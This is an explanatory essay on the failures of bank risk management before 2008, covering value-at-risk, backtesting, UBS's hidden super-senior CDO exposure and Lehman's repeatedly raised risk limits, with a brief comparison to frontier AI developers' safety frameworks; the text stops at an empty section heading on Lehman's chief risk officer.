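# Why bank risk management failed before 2008, and what frontier AI developers can learn from it

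## How large banks measured and governed risk before 2008

Bank risk management means estimating how much the bank could lose and keeping its positions within the loss its board has agreed to bear. By 2006 the largest banks had specialist risk staff, daily loss estimates from computer models, and committees to review them. Regulators trusted the models enough to let banks use them to calculate part of their own capital requirements. Between mid-2007 and late 2008 several of these banks lost so much that governments had to rescue them, and the investment bank Lehman Brothers went bankrupt. The companies that build the most advanced AI systems now have their own limits, tests and risk officers, for harms that could be much larger than a trading loss. Whether they could repeat the banks' failures depends on which parts of the banks' risk management failed.

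### The three lines of defence

A bank's controls are usually described as three lines of defence. The first line is the traders, lenders and managers who take the risk and see each transaction as it happens. The second line, which measures the positions and reports on them, consists of an independent risk function, compliance, finance and the people who validate models. The third line is internal audit, which checks the work of the other two. *The "four lines of defence model" for financial institutions* (Arndorfer and Minto, 2015) points out that this model puts the basic duty of control on people whose main job is to bring in revenue.

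The label "three lines of defence" is slightly too modern for 2006, since the Institute of Internal Auditors formally set out the model only in 2013. Davies and Zhivitskaya (2018), in *Three Lines of Defence*, call its origins opaque, though the blog Reputability (2013) dates an implicit endorsement by Britain's financial regulator to 2003. The structure itself was already in the rules of the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, a group of regulators and central bankers that agrees capital standards for national authorities to adopt. The version issued shortly before the crisis (Basel Committee, 2005) required any bank that wanted to use its own models to have a risk control unit that was independent of the trading desks and reported directly to senior management. The unit had to compare the bank's exposures with its trading limits every day. The managers who read its reports had to be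 senior enough to make a single trader, or the whole bank, cut positions. Internal auditors had to review the entire process, ideally at least once a year.

In banks that had a chief risk officer (CRO), the CRO ran the second line. The Basel conditions included the independent unit but did not mention a CRO, and the push to make the post compulsory came after the crisis. Above the risk function, senior managers met in a risk committee to discuss large exposures. The board, sometimes through its own risk committee, approved the bank's risk appetite, the amount of risk the bank was willing to accept. The bank then turned this appetite into risk limits, numerical ceilings for each division and desk. A desk that reached its limit had to cut its position or ask for a higher limit.

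In an April 2006 speech, *A Bank Supervisor's Perspective on Enterprise Risk Management*, the Federal Reserve governor Susan Schmidt Bies warned that some firms managed each exposure well but paid too little attention to the total (Bies, 2006). She worried about pay schemes that reward sales without tracking control breaches, and she advised firms to reassess activities they had labelled "low risk", because a lack of past losses was not enough evidence for that label. But she also said that banks could now shed much of their credit risk by selling loans and using derivatives. Within eighteen months some of the largest banks were reporting heavy losses on mortgage risk that they had kept.

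### Value-at-risk

The main number in the daily reports was value-at-risk (VaR), the loss a portfolio should exceed on only a small, stated share of days. If a bank's 99% one-day VaR is $23 million, it expects to lose more than $23 million on one trading day in a hundred.

If a portfolio worth 1 billion dollars has a daily volatility (the standard deviation of daily returns) of 1%, one standard deviation is 10 million dollars. If returns follow a normal distribution (the bell curve) with an average of roughly zero, the worst 1% of days lie more than 2.33 standard deviations below the average. The 99% one-day VaR is then 2.33 × 10 million, or about 23 million dollars.

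Large banks held thousands of positions, and the Basel rules let each bank choose how to calculate value at risk (VaR) across them. In one common method, historical simulation, a bank applied the price changes from each day in a past period to its current positions, ranked the resulting profits and losses, and took as its VaR the loss exceeded on only 1% of those days. VaR was attractive because it measured the risk of a currency desk and a bond desk in the same unit, which a board could also use to set limits.

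However, these methods all rely on past prices, and the rules required only one year of them. The Basel Committee acknowledged in its *Overview of the Amendment to the Capital Accord to Incorporate Market Risks* (1996) that a short window could produce a very low measure of risk if it fell within an unusually long stable period. The years before mid-2007 were such a period. The best evidence on what happened next is the Senior Supervisors Group's *Observations on Risk Management Practices during the Recent Market Turbulence* (2008), in which seven regulators from five countries reviewed eleven of the largest banks and securities firms. When the firms recalculated VaR with data from the turmoil, most of the figures rose by between 30% and 80%, and some rose by 200% or more.

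### The losses beyond VaR

VaR's other weakness is that it marks where the worst days begin but not how bad they get, and a longer price history would not fix this. Suppose a position gains $1 million on 99.5% of days and loses $500 million on the other 0.5%. Only half of the worst 1% of days are then losses, so the day at the edge of that 1% has a gain of $1 million, and the 99% VaR shows no loss.

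This position loses about 1.5 million dollars a day on average. Yet it has a better than one in four chance of going a year of 250 trading days without a loss, and in such a year it earns 250 million dollars.

Expected shortfall deals with this by averaging the results beyond the VaR level, which for a 99% measure are those on the worst 1% of days. The bank loses 500 million dollars on half of those days and gains 1 million on the other half, so the expected shortfall is 250 − 0.5 = 249.5 million dollars. The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which hosts the Basel Committee, now publishes trading rules that use expected shortfall. It is a better measure, but somebody still has to know that the disaster is possible. If the bank's price history contains only the 1 million gains, expected shortfall shows no loss either.

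### Capital rules and backtesting

Capital is the money from shareholders and some long-term lenders that absorbs a bank's losses. The Basel Accord of 1988 required banks to hold capital equal to at least 8% of their assets, weighted by risk. In 1993 the Basel Committee proposed a standard formula for trading risk. Banks asked to use their own models instead, and in 1996 the Committee agreed to allow it. American regulators made it a requirement. Their final rule in the Federal Register (1996) required any bank with significant trading risk to use its own VaR model, with compliance mandatory from January 1998.

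The capital requirement was the higher of the previous day's VaR and three times the average VaR over the past sixty business days. VaR had to cover ten days instead of one, but banks could multiply the one-day figure by the square root of ten. For the 1 billion dollar portfolio, that gives a ten-day VaR of about 74 million dollars and a capital requirement of about 221 million.

Many banks thought the multiplier of three was too high, and some argued that their models were precise enough to need no multiplier. The Committee's *Overview* responded with a list of what the models missed. Market prices have "fat tails", meaning that extreme moves are more common than the bell curve implies. Volatilities and correlations can change abruptly, and models cannot adequately capture exceptional events. So the regulators did not think VaR was accurate, but they thought three times VaR was enough. It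 is not enough for the position in the previous example, whose one-day VaR is zero and stays zero when tripled. The ten-day shortcut, which multiplies the one-day VaR by the square root of ten, also gives zero. Yet the chance of at least one disaster over ten days is nearly 5%, and calculating the ten-day VaR directly gives about 491 million.

Regulators checked the models by backtesting, which compares each day's VaR with the profit or loss that followed. A day on which the loss is larger than the VaR is an exception. Over 250 days a correct 99% model should produce 2.5 exceptions on average. The Basel Committee's *Supervisory Framework for the Use of "Backtesting"* (1996) sorted banks into three zones by the count:

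| Zone | Exceptions in 250 days | Addition to the multiplier of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Green | 0 to 4 | none |
| Yellow | 5 to 9 | 0.40 to 0.85 |
| Red | 10 or more | 1.00 |

To avoid the addition, a bank in the yellow zone had to show that its model was sound. In the red zone, the addition was meant to be automatic.

The test is weak because there are so few exceptions to count. By the Committee's own figures, an accurate model will land in the yellow or red zone 10.8% of the time. A model that covers only 98% of days, and so produces twice as many exceptions as it should, will stay in the green zone 43.9% of the time. The zones also depend only on the number of exceptions, not their size, although the Committee told supervisors to worry more about losses far beyond the VaR. The position that loses 500 million on 0.5% of days would produce an average of 1.25 exceptions a year and be in the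 green zone about 99% of the time.

In the third quarter of 2007, firms surveyed by the Senior Supervisors Group each reported between two and sixteen exceptions, or days when losses exceeded their value-at-risk (VaR) estimates. At the 99% level, a sound model should produce fewer than one per quarter on average. Most of the firms nevertheless told the supervisors that their VaR systems had generally worked as expected, and attributed most of the exceptions to markets being more volatile and more correlated than the historical data implied. That is a fair description of what happened, but it offered boards little reassurance.

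### Stress tests

The Basel Committee required every bank that used its own models to run stress tests, which calculate what the bank would lose in a specified bad scenario. The tests were meant to cover rare, severe events that the ten-day, 99% VaR measure did not capture. Supervisors could ask a bank to test its portfolio against past shocks such as the stock market crash of 1987, the European currency crises of 1992 and 1993, or the fall in bond prices in early 1994. The bank also had to devise scenarios that would hurt its own portfolio. Senior managers were to review the results and reflect them in the bank's risk limits.

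None of the historical examples was a wave of mortgage defaults, so banks had to devise their own scenarios to prepare for one. The Senior Supervisors Group found that risk managers at some firms struggled to win acceptance for hypothetical scenarios because senior managers thought them extreme. Other firms ran severe tests, but credit markets then fell further, and for longer, than the tests had assumed. A bad result was supposed to lead to a smaller position or more capital, but the minimum capital requirement for trading risk came from the VaR formula, so a manager who disbelieved a scenario could ignore it with little immediate consequence.

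### The early critics of VaR, and its defenders

Academics had set out much of this years earlier. In 2001 the Basel Committee was consulting on Basel II, a revision of the Accord that would let banks use their own models for more kinds of risk. Daníelsson, Embrechts and colleagues (2001) told the Committee to "reconsider before it is too late" in *An Academic Response to Basel II*.

Their main argument was that risk models treat markets like the weather, as unaffected by the forecast, even though market prices depend on what traders do. If many banks use similar models, a fall in prices leads them all to sell at once, which pushes prices down further. Their example was October 1998, when the dollar fell from 131 to 112 yen in two days as banks and hedge funds all tried to exit the same bet. Daníelsson (2001), in *The Emperor has no Clothes*, concluded that statistics from stable times give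 little guidance in a crisis.

They also attacked VaR as a measure. A VaR of 1 million dollars is compatible with a worst loss of 1.1 million or of 100 million, and a bank can use options to push its risk into the worst 1% of outcomes, which the capital rules do not measure. A 99% one-day loss occurs about 2.5 times a year, while the banking crises that capital is meant to prevent are extremely rare. Adding up the VaRs of separate positions can also understate their combined risk. One copy of the position that can lose 500 million has a VaR that shows no loss. If a bank holds three independent copies, the chance that at least one fails on a given day is 1.5%, which exceeds 1%, so the combined VaR is 498 million. The critics were just as doubtful about credit ratings, which Basel II would use to set capital for many loans and which they found inconsistent and slow to change.

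Regulators and the banks themselves were the main defenders of VaR, and their arguments were practical. The Basel Committee argued that a clear backtesting framework, "though limited and imperfect", was better than a regulator's unaided judgement or a rule with no incentives in it. It never claimed that backtesting could reliably separate good models from bad ones. A bank whose model failed too often would have to hold more capital, and would therefore try to improve the model. Allowing for correlations gave banks a reason to diversify. Some practitioners also valued VaR as an alarm. One firm told the Senior Supervisors Group that it liked a 95% threshold because losses crossed it more often, and each crossing gave managers a reason to ask questions.

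The critics' arguments about hidden tail losses and unreliable ratings closely fit the losses of 2007. Their claim that VaR rules can themselves cause a crash has held up less well. It rested on simulations and on episodes in other markets, and the regulators' review traced most of the early damage to large positions that banks had chosen to keep. The Basel Committee later accepted that the 1996 framework "does not capture some key risks".

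### Mortgage securities and the events of 2007 and 2008

A mortgage-backed security is a bond that pays its holders out of a pool of home loans. In the years before 2007, many of these loans were subprime, meaning the borrowers had weak credit records. A collateralised debt obligation (CDO) is a pool of debts divided into layers, called tranches, whose investors take losses in a fixed order. Many CDOs held slices of mortgage-backed securities. The super-senior tranche loses money only after every tranche beneath it is wiped out, and before 2007 banks treated it as almost free of risk. In a $1 billion CDO with a $700 million super-senior tranche, for example, investors in the lower tranches would bear the first $300 million of losses. This protects the super-senior tranche as long as the underlying mortgages do not default together.

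Such a tranche resembles the position with the invisible VaR because it earns a small, steady income but can lose a very large amount in an event that the data do not contain. It also rarely traded, so there was hardly any price history to model. Some banks used the history of Aaa-rated company bonds instead, because the rating agencies had given the tranches the same grade. But a company bond loses value mostly because of trouble at one company, while a CDO is sensitive to shocks that hit the whole market, and its senior tranche becomes more sensitive as losses erode the tranches below it. This is a clear case of model risk, the risk of loss from relying on a model that is wrong or that cannot measure the thing in question.

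By the regulators' yardstick the firms still looked healthy. Those in the Senior Supervisors Group's review generally entered the turmoil with capital well above the required level. The main events then ran as follows:

- **Summer 2006:** Managers at some banks begin to raise worries about the mortgage market with their senior executives.
- **Summer 2007:** Subprime securities lose value. Investors stop buying much of the short-term debt that depends on them, and in August the French bank BNP Paribas freezes three funds.
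- **Autumn 2007:** Large banks announce heavy write-downs, mostly on super-senior tranches of subprime CDOs.
- **March 2008:** The investment bank Bear Stearns runs short of cash and agrees to a sale to JPMorgan. The Federal Reserve (2008) uses its emergency powers to open a lending facility for securities firms.
- **September 2008:** Lehman Brothers files for bankruptcy on the 15th. The Federal Reserve rescues the insurer AIG the next day, and within the week the British bank HBOS agrees to a takeover by Lloyds TSB.
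- **October 2008:** The American and British governments commit public money to their banks, and the Swiss authorities rescue UBS.

### Frontier AI developers and their safety frameworks

A frontier AI developer is a company that trains AI models that are among the most capable in existence. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind are the best known. A frontier safety framework is such a company's published policy on which model capabilities call for which safeguards. It sets capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability, such as being able to give real help to someone who wants to make a biological weapon. The company tests its models for these abilities. If a model reaches a threshold, the framework calls for stronger protection against theft and misuse, or for holding the model back until that protection exists. The thresholds correspond roughly to a bank's risk limits, and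 the tests to its risk models.

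## UBS: subprime securities that were missing from the risk reports

UBS, the largest Swiss bank, had a reputation for caution. After losing heavily on Swiss commercial mortgages in the 1990s, it strictly preferred securities that were easy to sell over loans that were not. Yet in 2007 and the first half of 2008 it wrote down its holdings of American mortgage and related securities by about $42.8 billion, far more than most of its competitors. The bank's regulator, the Swiss Federal Banking Commission, concluded in *Subprime Crisis* (2008), the main public account, that UBS did not know how large its exposure was until the beginning of August 2007. The largest source of loss, about $21.7 billion, was the super-senior tranches of CDOs.

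### How the position grew

The board of UBS wanted its investment bank to become a market leader, but it was weak in fixed income, the trading of bonds and other debt. In 2005 UBS announced an internal hedge fund, Dillon Read Capital Management (DRCM). According to Fortune's *How UBS came undone*, DRCM took more than 100 of the investment bank's best and most senior people, nearly all from the fixed-income desks. The Sunday Telegraph (2008) reported that consultants then advised the new head of fixed income to expand in CDOs, and that the board approved a growth strategy in March 2006.

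The CDO desk bought mortgage securities, held them in a "warehouse" until it had enough for a CDO, and sold tranches of it to investors. UBS earned fees for this. But the super-senior tranche paid so little interest that outside investors rarely wanted it, so the desk kept it. The Commission found that, at least towards the end of the boom, the CDO business worked only because banks such as UBS, Merrill Lynch and Citigroup were willing to keep these tranches. UBS's fixed-income managers saw this willingness as part of a successful business model. They could also have seen it as a sign that investors didn't want a large part of the product at the price offered.

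By the time the crisis began, UBS held about $50 billion of super-seniors. Some were left over from its own deals, but it had also bought $20.8 billion from third parties, according to its April 2008 report to shareholders, which Salmon quotes in *How UBS Lost Money on Super-Senior Bonds*. Other investors found these securities unattractive, but UBS's internal funding made them profitable for the desk, so it sought more of them.

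UBS could borrow cheaply because of its AA+ credit rating, and it lent this money to all its businesses on the same terms. A desk paid no more to fund assets that were risky or hard to sell, and nobody required the length of the loan to match the time it would take to sell the asset. Suppose a tranche pays 0.2 percentage points a year more than it costs to fund and hedge. A $1 billion holding then earns only $2 million a year, but a $50 billion holding earns $100 million. An extra internal charge of 0.2 points for illiquidity would remove the profit. These figures are illustrative, but the Commission also said that the margin was so thin that the position had to be very large to be worth having.

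Senior managers had discussed both obvious remedies, which were hard limits on the balance sheet and a better way of pricing internal funds. They had worried about the balance sheet's growth since 2005, but in March 2007 the group's risk subcommittee rejected a request for hard limits and told the treasurer to keep working on the pricing. UBS introduced the new pricing in the second and third quarters of 2007 and the hard limits in the middle of the year.

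### Hedges that covered the first few per cent

The desk bought protection on many of its super-seniors. In the largest group, known as AMPS (Amplified Mortgage Portfolio), the protection typically covered the first 2% to 4% of losses. UBS had chosen that level from statistical analyses of past price movements, which indicated that it would cover any loss. The desk therefore counted these positions as fully hedged.

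If UBS held a $1 billion tranche with 3% protection, the seller of the protection would bear the first $30 million of losses. UBS would lose nothing if the tranche's value fell by 2%, but $270 million if it fell by 30%. The $21.7 billion of write-downs on about $50 billion of super-seniors is about 43%, more than ten times what a 4% hedge covers. According to the shareholder report passages that Salmon quotes, super-seniors accounted for half of UBS's losses up to the end of 2007, and AMPS positions for about 63% of that half. Applied to the $18.7 billion of subprime write-downs that UBS reported for 2007, those shares imply a loss of about $6 billion on the AMPS positions, which the desk had considered fully hedged.

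UBS hedged other tranches with bond insurers, whose ability to pay weakened along with the CDOs they insured. It had not yet bought direct hedges for some tranches. Even so, the fixed-income managers believed that turning mortgage securities into a CDO and keeping the top tranche made the bank safer, because UBS usually hedged the tranche but didn't hedge the securities while they were in the warehouse.

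### How the tranches became "VaR neutral"

UBS calculated VaR by historical simulation, using five years of prices. The super-seniors had AAA ratings, and the Swiss Federal Banking Commission found that UBS gave those ratings too much weight in its risk measures. Before August 2007 the bank did not account for the difference between a AAA-rated CDO tranche and a AAA-rated company or government bond.

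Suppose the largest fall in the price history used for AAA securities is 1%. On a $1 billion tranche, this gives a possible loss of $10 million. The hedge covers the first $30 million of losses, so the calculated loss after hedging is zero, and it stays zero if the bank buys fifty tranches hedged this way. The bank called such positions "VaR neutral". It used past prices both to set the size of the hedge and to test whether the hedge was large enough, so the test could hardly fail.

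Because the tranches were VaR neutral, they did not appear in key internal risk reports. They also required little regulatory capital. Senior managers might still have noticed them in a simple list of what the bank owned, but they had no concise overview of the total subprime position. They received net figures, from which UBS had already subtracted hedged positions, so a $1 billion tranche with $30 million of protection counted as hedged and disappeared. A gross report would have shown both the $1 billion of tranches and the $30 million of protection, which would have made the problem clear without any mathematics.

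Netting also weakened the bank's other controls. In its annual report for 2007, UBS explained that its concentration limits offset long positions (which gain when prices rise) against short positions (which gain when they fall) if it considered both sensitive to the same risk factor. It tracked the assets underlying its securities only by broad category. A hedge on better mortgage securities could therefore seem to cancel a holding of worse ones. Fortune described this happening on the home equity loan desk, which held subprime securities but had hedges on investment-grade ones. The subprime securities fell much faster than the hedges gained. In August 2007 UBS's total exposure to the American mortgage market was 173.8 billion Swiss francs long and 66.1 billion short.

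UBS also misjudged holdings other than the super-seniors. DRCM's strategies, which made little use of super-seniors, accounted for about 22% of all the write-downs. The desk that managed the group's spare cash had invested part of it in highly rated asset-backed securities, assuming it could sell them within a month at an acceptable price. It could not, and UBS wrote down this liquidity reserve by $1.99 billion.

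### Twenty-nine exceptions, all of them late

UBS reported 29 backtesting exceptions for 2007, which raised its capital multiplier. The red zone of the Basel rules starts at ten exceptions, and the Basel Committee calculated that an accurate model would have ten or fewer in 99.99% of years.

The exceptions began only when markets broke down at the end of July. From then until the end of the year, UBS had an exception on about one trading day in four. In the third quarter, UBS had 16 exceptions and Credit Suisse, its Swiss rival, had seven at the same confidence level, according to *VAR exceptions reflect volatile season* in the trade magazine *Risk*. So market turmoil alone does not explain UBS's count, though the two banks held different portfolios.

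Before that summer, UBS had not had an exception since 1998. An accurate model should have produced about 21 over the roughly 2,100 trading days from the start of 1999 to the middle of 2007. Having none suggests that VaR was too high for the ordinary risks UBS was running, or that other income was hiding losses. The Basel Committee had warned in 1996 that including fee income in the daily results could mask problems with a model. But the rules penalised only an excess of exceptions, so a model with none stayed in the green zone.

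VaR gave no early warning either. The group's average one-day VaR was 173 million Swiss francs in 2006 and 165 million in 2007. The average ten-day VaR, which UBS used for its internal limits, rose from 429 million to 535 million, but both figures are tiny compared with the eventual losses. In early 2008 UBS decided to remove many of the mortgage positions from VaR because it judged that their markets were illiquid and that ten-day VaR did not adequately measure their risks. At the end of 2007 those positions had added about 260 million francs to the investment bank's ten-day VaR. Updating the price history to include more of November and December would have more than tripled that contribution without any change in the bank's holdings.

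### The checks that could have caught it

Stress tests were the group executive board's main tool for managing risk, but UBS based them on historical statistics too. *UBS report lists failures in risk management*, *Risk*'s summary of the shareholder report, attributed the optimism of both measures to five years of "relatively positive growth" and added that UBS had failed to analyse the risks specific to the housing market. According to the Swiss Federal Banking Commission, UBS had considered more aggressive parameters, which might have helped it anticipate the crisis, but rejected them as unrealistic. The bank's governing bodies did not challenge the stress-test scenarios enough.

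For the AMPS hedges, UBS started the approval process only after it had bought or kept the tranche, so reviewers may have had little real choice. It also approved transactions one at a time, and no single deal showed how large the business had become. UBS had a separate process for new lines of business, which would have looked at the AMPS trades as a whole and might have led to a limit on their volume. Staff were preparing such a review in mid-2007 but dropped it when the market collapsed.

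Most business lines had no nominal limit, meaning a cap on the face value of the securities they held, whatever their rating or hedge. According to Fortune, the shareholder report states that in 2006 and 2007 there were "no aggregate notional limits" on the CDO warehouse pipeline either. This was probably the most important missing control, because it would have worked even if everyone at the bank was wrong about the risk. A limit of, say, $10 billion on super-seniors doesn't depend on estimating how likely they are to lose value. Managers can raise such a limit, and in the second quarter of 2007 the fixed-income managers were considering a request for higher risk limits so that they could keep more super-seniors. But to raise a nominal limit to $50 billion, someone would have had to show senior management that figure.

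While the group's risk subcommittee was discussing DRCM's losses, internal audit pointed out that a AAA-rated CDO tranche could lose its protection quickly. The Commission found no evidence that anyone followed this up. The subcommittee did ask for an in-depth review, the "Deep Dive", of whether the investment bank had risks like DRCM's, but the results arrived after the crisis had begun. In its many audits of the investment bank, internal audit repeatedly criticised the bank's systems and approval processes but never warned about subprime securities themselves.

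UBS's own research analysts published a good deal of evidence that the subprime market was deteriorating, including an investor presentation titled "How Bad is 2006 Subprime Collateral?" From the beginning of 2007, they also considered it a crucial question whether banks could value these securities properly with models or should rely on the ABX, a set of market indices for subprime securities. UBS kept using models for its super-seniors, and in November 2007 the rating agency Moody's noted that this could lead to smaller write-downs than at banks that used the index, according to *UBS startles market with $14 billion writedown* in *Risk*.

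According to the Commission, the analysts did not expect AAA-rated securities to suffer, so they never warned about the super-seniors. Someone in risk control would have had to work out what the analysts' evidence about the loans meant for the top tranche, and nobody did so in time.

### Greed as an explanation

The Swiss Federal Banking Commission found no evidence that managers had deliberately damaged the bank, or had "consciously incurred incalculable risks" solely to get a higher bonus. It also did not find that risk staff had recognised the danger and ignored it. In its view, the people who built the position relied on the bank's risk controls and believed that UBS was well protected.

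Some of the evidence for this is weaker than it looks. The Commission pointed to the desk's continued buying in the second quarter of 2007 and to optimistic reports to senior management, but a trader who cared only about that year's bonus would have done both. A fixed-income planning paper from the end of May 2007 is more persuasive. It forecast considerable growth in securitisation and called for much higher VaR limits, and it had not been presented to the investment bank's management committee. That makes it harder to dismiss as a sales pitch to superiors, although the plan may have been to present it later.

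The bank's treatment of other risks also fits the Commission's view. UBS repeatedly turned down requests for higher limits and for leveraged finance deals, which are loans to companies that already carry heavy debt. It was willing to refuse profitable business that looked dangerous. It accepted the super-seniors because they had the qualities a cautious bank wanted. They were highly rated, supposedly easy to sell and apparently hedged.

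The strongest evidence on the other side comes from The Sunday Telegraph, which reported that risk managers from Zurich examined a $25 billion book of American mortgage positions in 2002 and warned that UBS would need six months to a year to sell it. A stress test with a 20% to 30% fall in property prices then produced a loss of only $500 million, or 2% of the book, and they could not explain the result. They advised against letting the business grow, and a senior risk officer suggested they look for work elsewhere. The newspaper also quoted an unnamed manager who said people inside UBS knew that a collapse of the American property market was the bank's most dangerous risk.

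UBS replied that its losses came from securities based on mortgages issued in 2006 and 2007, not from its 2002 positions. That is a reasonable answer for the super-seniors, since the CDO desk had hardly begun to accumulate them before 2006, but it does not address how the analysts were treated. If the story is accurate, risk staff at UBS had reason to think they could lose their jobs for pressing an unwelcome point. The Commission itself described daily pressure from the trading side for quick, favourable decisions, and said that risk checks tended to be done as quickly and sparingly as possible. Even sincere risk staff can fail to look very hard under those conditions.

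The Commission's finding on bonuses is also narrow. It rules out that people knew the risk was incalculable and took it only for the money, but pay could still have shaped what they believed and how carefully they checked. UBS admitted that its pay structure gave "insufficient incentives to protect the UBS franchise long-term", as quoted by Lanka Business Online. When it announced a loss of 20.9 billion francs for 2008, the bank said it had put too much emphasis on growth, particularly in its compensation systems, as *Risk* reported in *UBS admits Sfr20.9 billion loss for 2008*.

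So greed is at best a partial explanation. Traders had an incentive to build the position, but traders at every bank want to make profitable trades, and risk management exists to stop trades that could sink the firm. The threat of punishment would probably not have deterred a trader who believed the tranche was safe. Reporting gross positions, capping their nominal size or charging a realistic rate for funding would have constrained traders whether or not they believed it was safe.

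### How far to trust the inquiry

The Commission first required UBS to investigate itself, using a detailed questionnaire, then made its own inquiries and spoke to the people responsible. It confirmed UBS's conclusions "in all relevant aspects". According to Global Custodian's *UBS Issues Shareholder Report On Write-downs*, the bank's general counsel and internal audit department prepared the original report, with help from two law firms and the accountants PricewaterhouseCoopers. KPMG checked only that the version for shareholders was a reasonable summary.

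UBS's account of the net reporting and the missing ceilings is fairly reliable, because the bank had the records of its positions, limits and committee decisions, and had little reason to invent failures that made it look incompetent. Its evidence on motive deserves more caution, because a general counsel has obvious reasons to prefer a finding of error to one of deliberate misconduct, and internal audit was one of the checks that had failed. UBS did not set out to establish the responsibility of individual managers.

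The Commission was not neutral either, because it had supervised UBS throughout. It acknowledged that supervisors had also missed the danger, but wrote that no one could have foreseen the practical implications of the crisis or its speed. Yet it recorded that some of UBS's competitors had started to cut their exposure in the third quarter of 2006. It held that UBS had violated the legal requirement of proper business conduct and called the failure a "grave omission", but took no action against any current director or executive.

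In 2010, on the recommendation of a Swiss parliamentary committee, UBS published a longer account of its losses, but it did not settle the question of motive. Swissinfo reported that UBS now described its poorly planned growth strategy in investment banking as a "significant" contributor, and that the board had decided not to sue the former managers. As a result, their account of what they knew was never tested in a lawsuit by the bank.

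Neither UBS nor the Commission tried to work out how much each weakness contributed to the losses. The Commission thought the combination mattered most, and that no single weakness was proof of bad management. An inquiry into one bank can't do much to show which weaknesses mattered, since many of the same ones may have existed at banks that lost far less.

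## Lehman Brothers: risk limits raised when the business reached them

Lehman Brothers' risk reports showed risk rising past the agreed limit, and senior managers raised the limit. This differs from UBS, where the risk reports missed the largest position. The main evidence is the 2,200-page *Report of Anton R. Valukas, Examiner* (Valukas, 2010), which came from a court-ordered investigation into Lehman's bankruptcy.

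Lehman had traditionally bought loans and property to repackage and sell, which its staff called the "moving" business. In 2006 it turned to the "storage" business, investing its own money for longer in commercial property, private equity and leveraged loans to indebted companies. These assets were hard to sell in a downturn. Lehman had only about $25 billion of capital for about $700 billion of assets, so a fall of less than 4% in the assets' value would have wiped out its capital.

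### The risk appetite figure

Lehman defined its "risk appetite" as the amount it could lose in a year from market moves, defaults and sudden events and still make an acceptable profit. Every day, staff calculated how much of this amount each business, each division and the whole firm was using, and compared the results with limits set at the start of the year.

Managers treated the limits on single businesses as fairly soft. The firm-wide limit was the hardest. If the firm exceeded it, a committee of the top executives, the chief risk officer and the chief financial officer had to decide what to do. One witness told Valukas that the firm then had to cut risk immediately, but most said that senior managers could also grant a temporary exemption or raise the limit.

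When a firm defines its risk limit by profit, the limit rises with its profit forecast, even if its assets are no safer. Suppose a firm expects to earn $5 billion before any losses and would accept a profit of $2.7 billion, so it can afford to lose $2.3 billion. If its forecast rises to $6 billion, it can afford to lose $3.3 billion. The forecast is likely to be highest at the top of a boom, when the assets may be most overpriced.

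### Three increases in about a year

| Date | Firm-wide limit | Events |
|---|---|---|
| Fiscal 2006 | $2.3 billion | Lehman starts to invest more of its own money |
| End of 2006 | $3.3 billion | First increase, for fiscal 2007 |
| May 2007 | $3.3 billion | Lehman commits to the Archstone property deal but leaves it out of the usage figure |
| June 2007 | $3.3 billion | Usage almost reaches the limit, even without Archstone |
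| By October 2007 | Above $3.3 billion | Second increase, to make room for Archstone; usage is still more than 20% over the limit |
| December 2007 | $4.0 billion | Third increase |

The chief risk officer, Madelyn Antoncic, had argued for a first increase to only $2.6 or $2.7 billion. In March 2006 Lehman's executives had projected that risk appetite would grow by 15% a year, in step with the firm's capital, which would have put the limit at about $2.65 billion. Instead, they raised it by 43%. They also changed how they calculated the limit, and under the old method the new one would have been several hundred million dollars lower.

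Lehman and the property company Tishman Speyer agreed to buy Archstone, which owned more than 88,000 American apartments, for about $22 billion. Lehman's part included about $2.3 billion of "bridge equity", an ownership stake that it planned to sell to other investors within about six months of completing the purchase. Lehman's risk managers said they had minimal input into the decision. Nobody seems to have calculated beforehand how much of Lehman's risk appetite limit the deal would use, though it was so large that it was certain to breach the limit. Until August, Lehman left the bridge equity out of the risk total it compared with that limit.

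The size of the later breaches is not entirely clear. The examiner's report gives average monthly excesses of $608 million for September 2007 and $670 million for October, but these figures come from a chart headed "High Yield Total" and may cover only leveraged loans. The 20% excess in October was firm-wide, and 20% of a limit above $3.3 billion is more than $660 million.

In his testimony to Congress, *Public Policy Issues Raised by the Report of the Lehman Bankruptcy Examiner* (2010), Valukas said that Lehman would not have bought Archstone if it had kept to its limits. He also said that its models had measured risk accurately and given accurate warnings. That overstates their accuracy, because Lehman left its largest single investment out of the figures for about three months. In an internal email in September 2008, Vincent DiMassimo of Lehman wrote that the risk appetite measures had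 not given clear enough warning.

### Limits on single deals and on property

Lehman also had a single-transaction limit for leveraged loans, with one ceiling on the size of a loan and another on the estimated loss. Both depended partly on the firm's equity, and because Lehman had less equity than its rivals, it had to turn down deals they could accept. In late 2006 management decided to stop enforcing the limit. Antoncic objected, and so did Alex Kirk, who was responsible for the leveraged loan business and might have been expected to welcome the change. The chief executive, Richard Fuld, the president, Joseph Gregory, and the head of investment banking, Hugh McGee, overruled them.

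By July 2007 Lehman had committed to about 30 deals that exceeded the $250 million loss ceiling, some by a factor of six. Nine would have exceeded even a proposed new ceiling of $400 million. On 24 of its largest deals, Lehman had promised about $10 billion more than the old limit would have allowed.

Lehman raised its commercial property group's risk appetite limit from $600 million to $720 million for 2007, and management later decided not to hold the group to any such limit. In June 2007 a risk manager reported that Paul Hughson, a senior executive in the group, felt "trapped" because his superiors wanted more growth when he was already over his limits. Lehman also had concentration limits, meant to keep it from depending too much on one kind of business. It eventually exceeded them by 70% in commercial property and 100% in leveraged loans.

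That summer some executives began to doubt that Lehman could fund everything it had promised. Its policy was to have at least $2 billion more long-term funding than it needed, but an internal projection at the end of July showed a shortfall of $14.5 billion by October. Ian Lowitt, then co-chief administrative officer, wrote to a colleague that "markets do seize up" and that this was why a firm has concentration limits.

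### Stress tests without the riskiest assets

Lehman ran monthly stress tests on 13 or 14 scenarios, such as the 1987 stock market crash and the Russian crisis of 1998. When it introduced the tests in about 2005, it included only assets that traded freely. It owned little property or private equity then, so leaving them out made little difference. But Lehman kept the exclusions after it changed its strategy, even though its internal auditors advised it in early 2007 to address the portfolio's main risks, including illiquidity and concentration. Until late 2007 the tests also omitted, apparently by accident, leveraged loans that Lehman had promised but not yet made.

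In 2008 risk staff ran experimental tests that included the missing property and private equity. One projected a loss of $9.4 billion, with $7.4 billion from the assets previously left out. Another projected $13.4 billion, with $10.9 billion from those assets. The regular tests therefore left out about four-fifths of the loss. Lehman had already bought the assets, and nobody showed these results to senior management.

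### The sidelining of the chief risk officer

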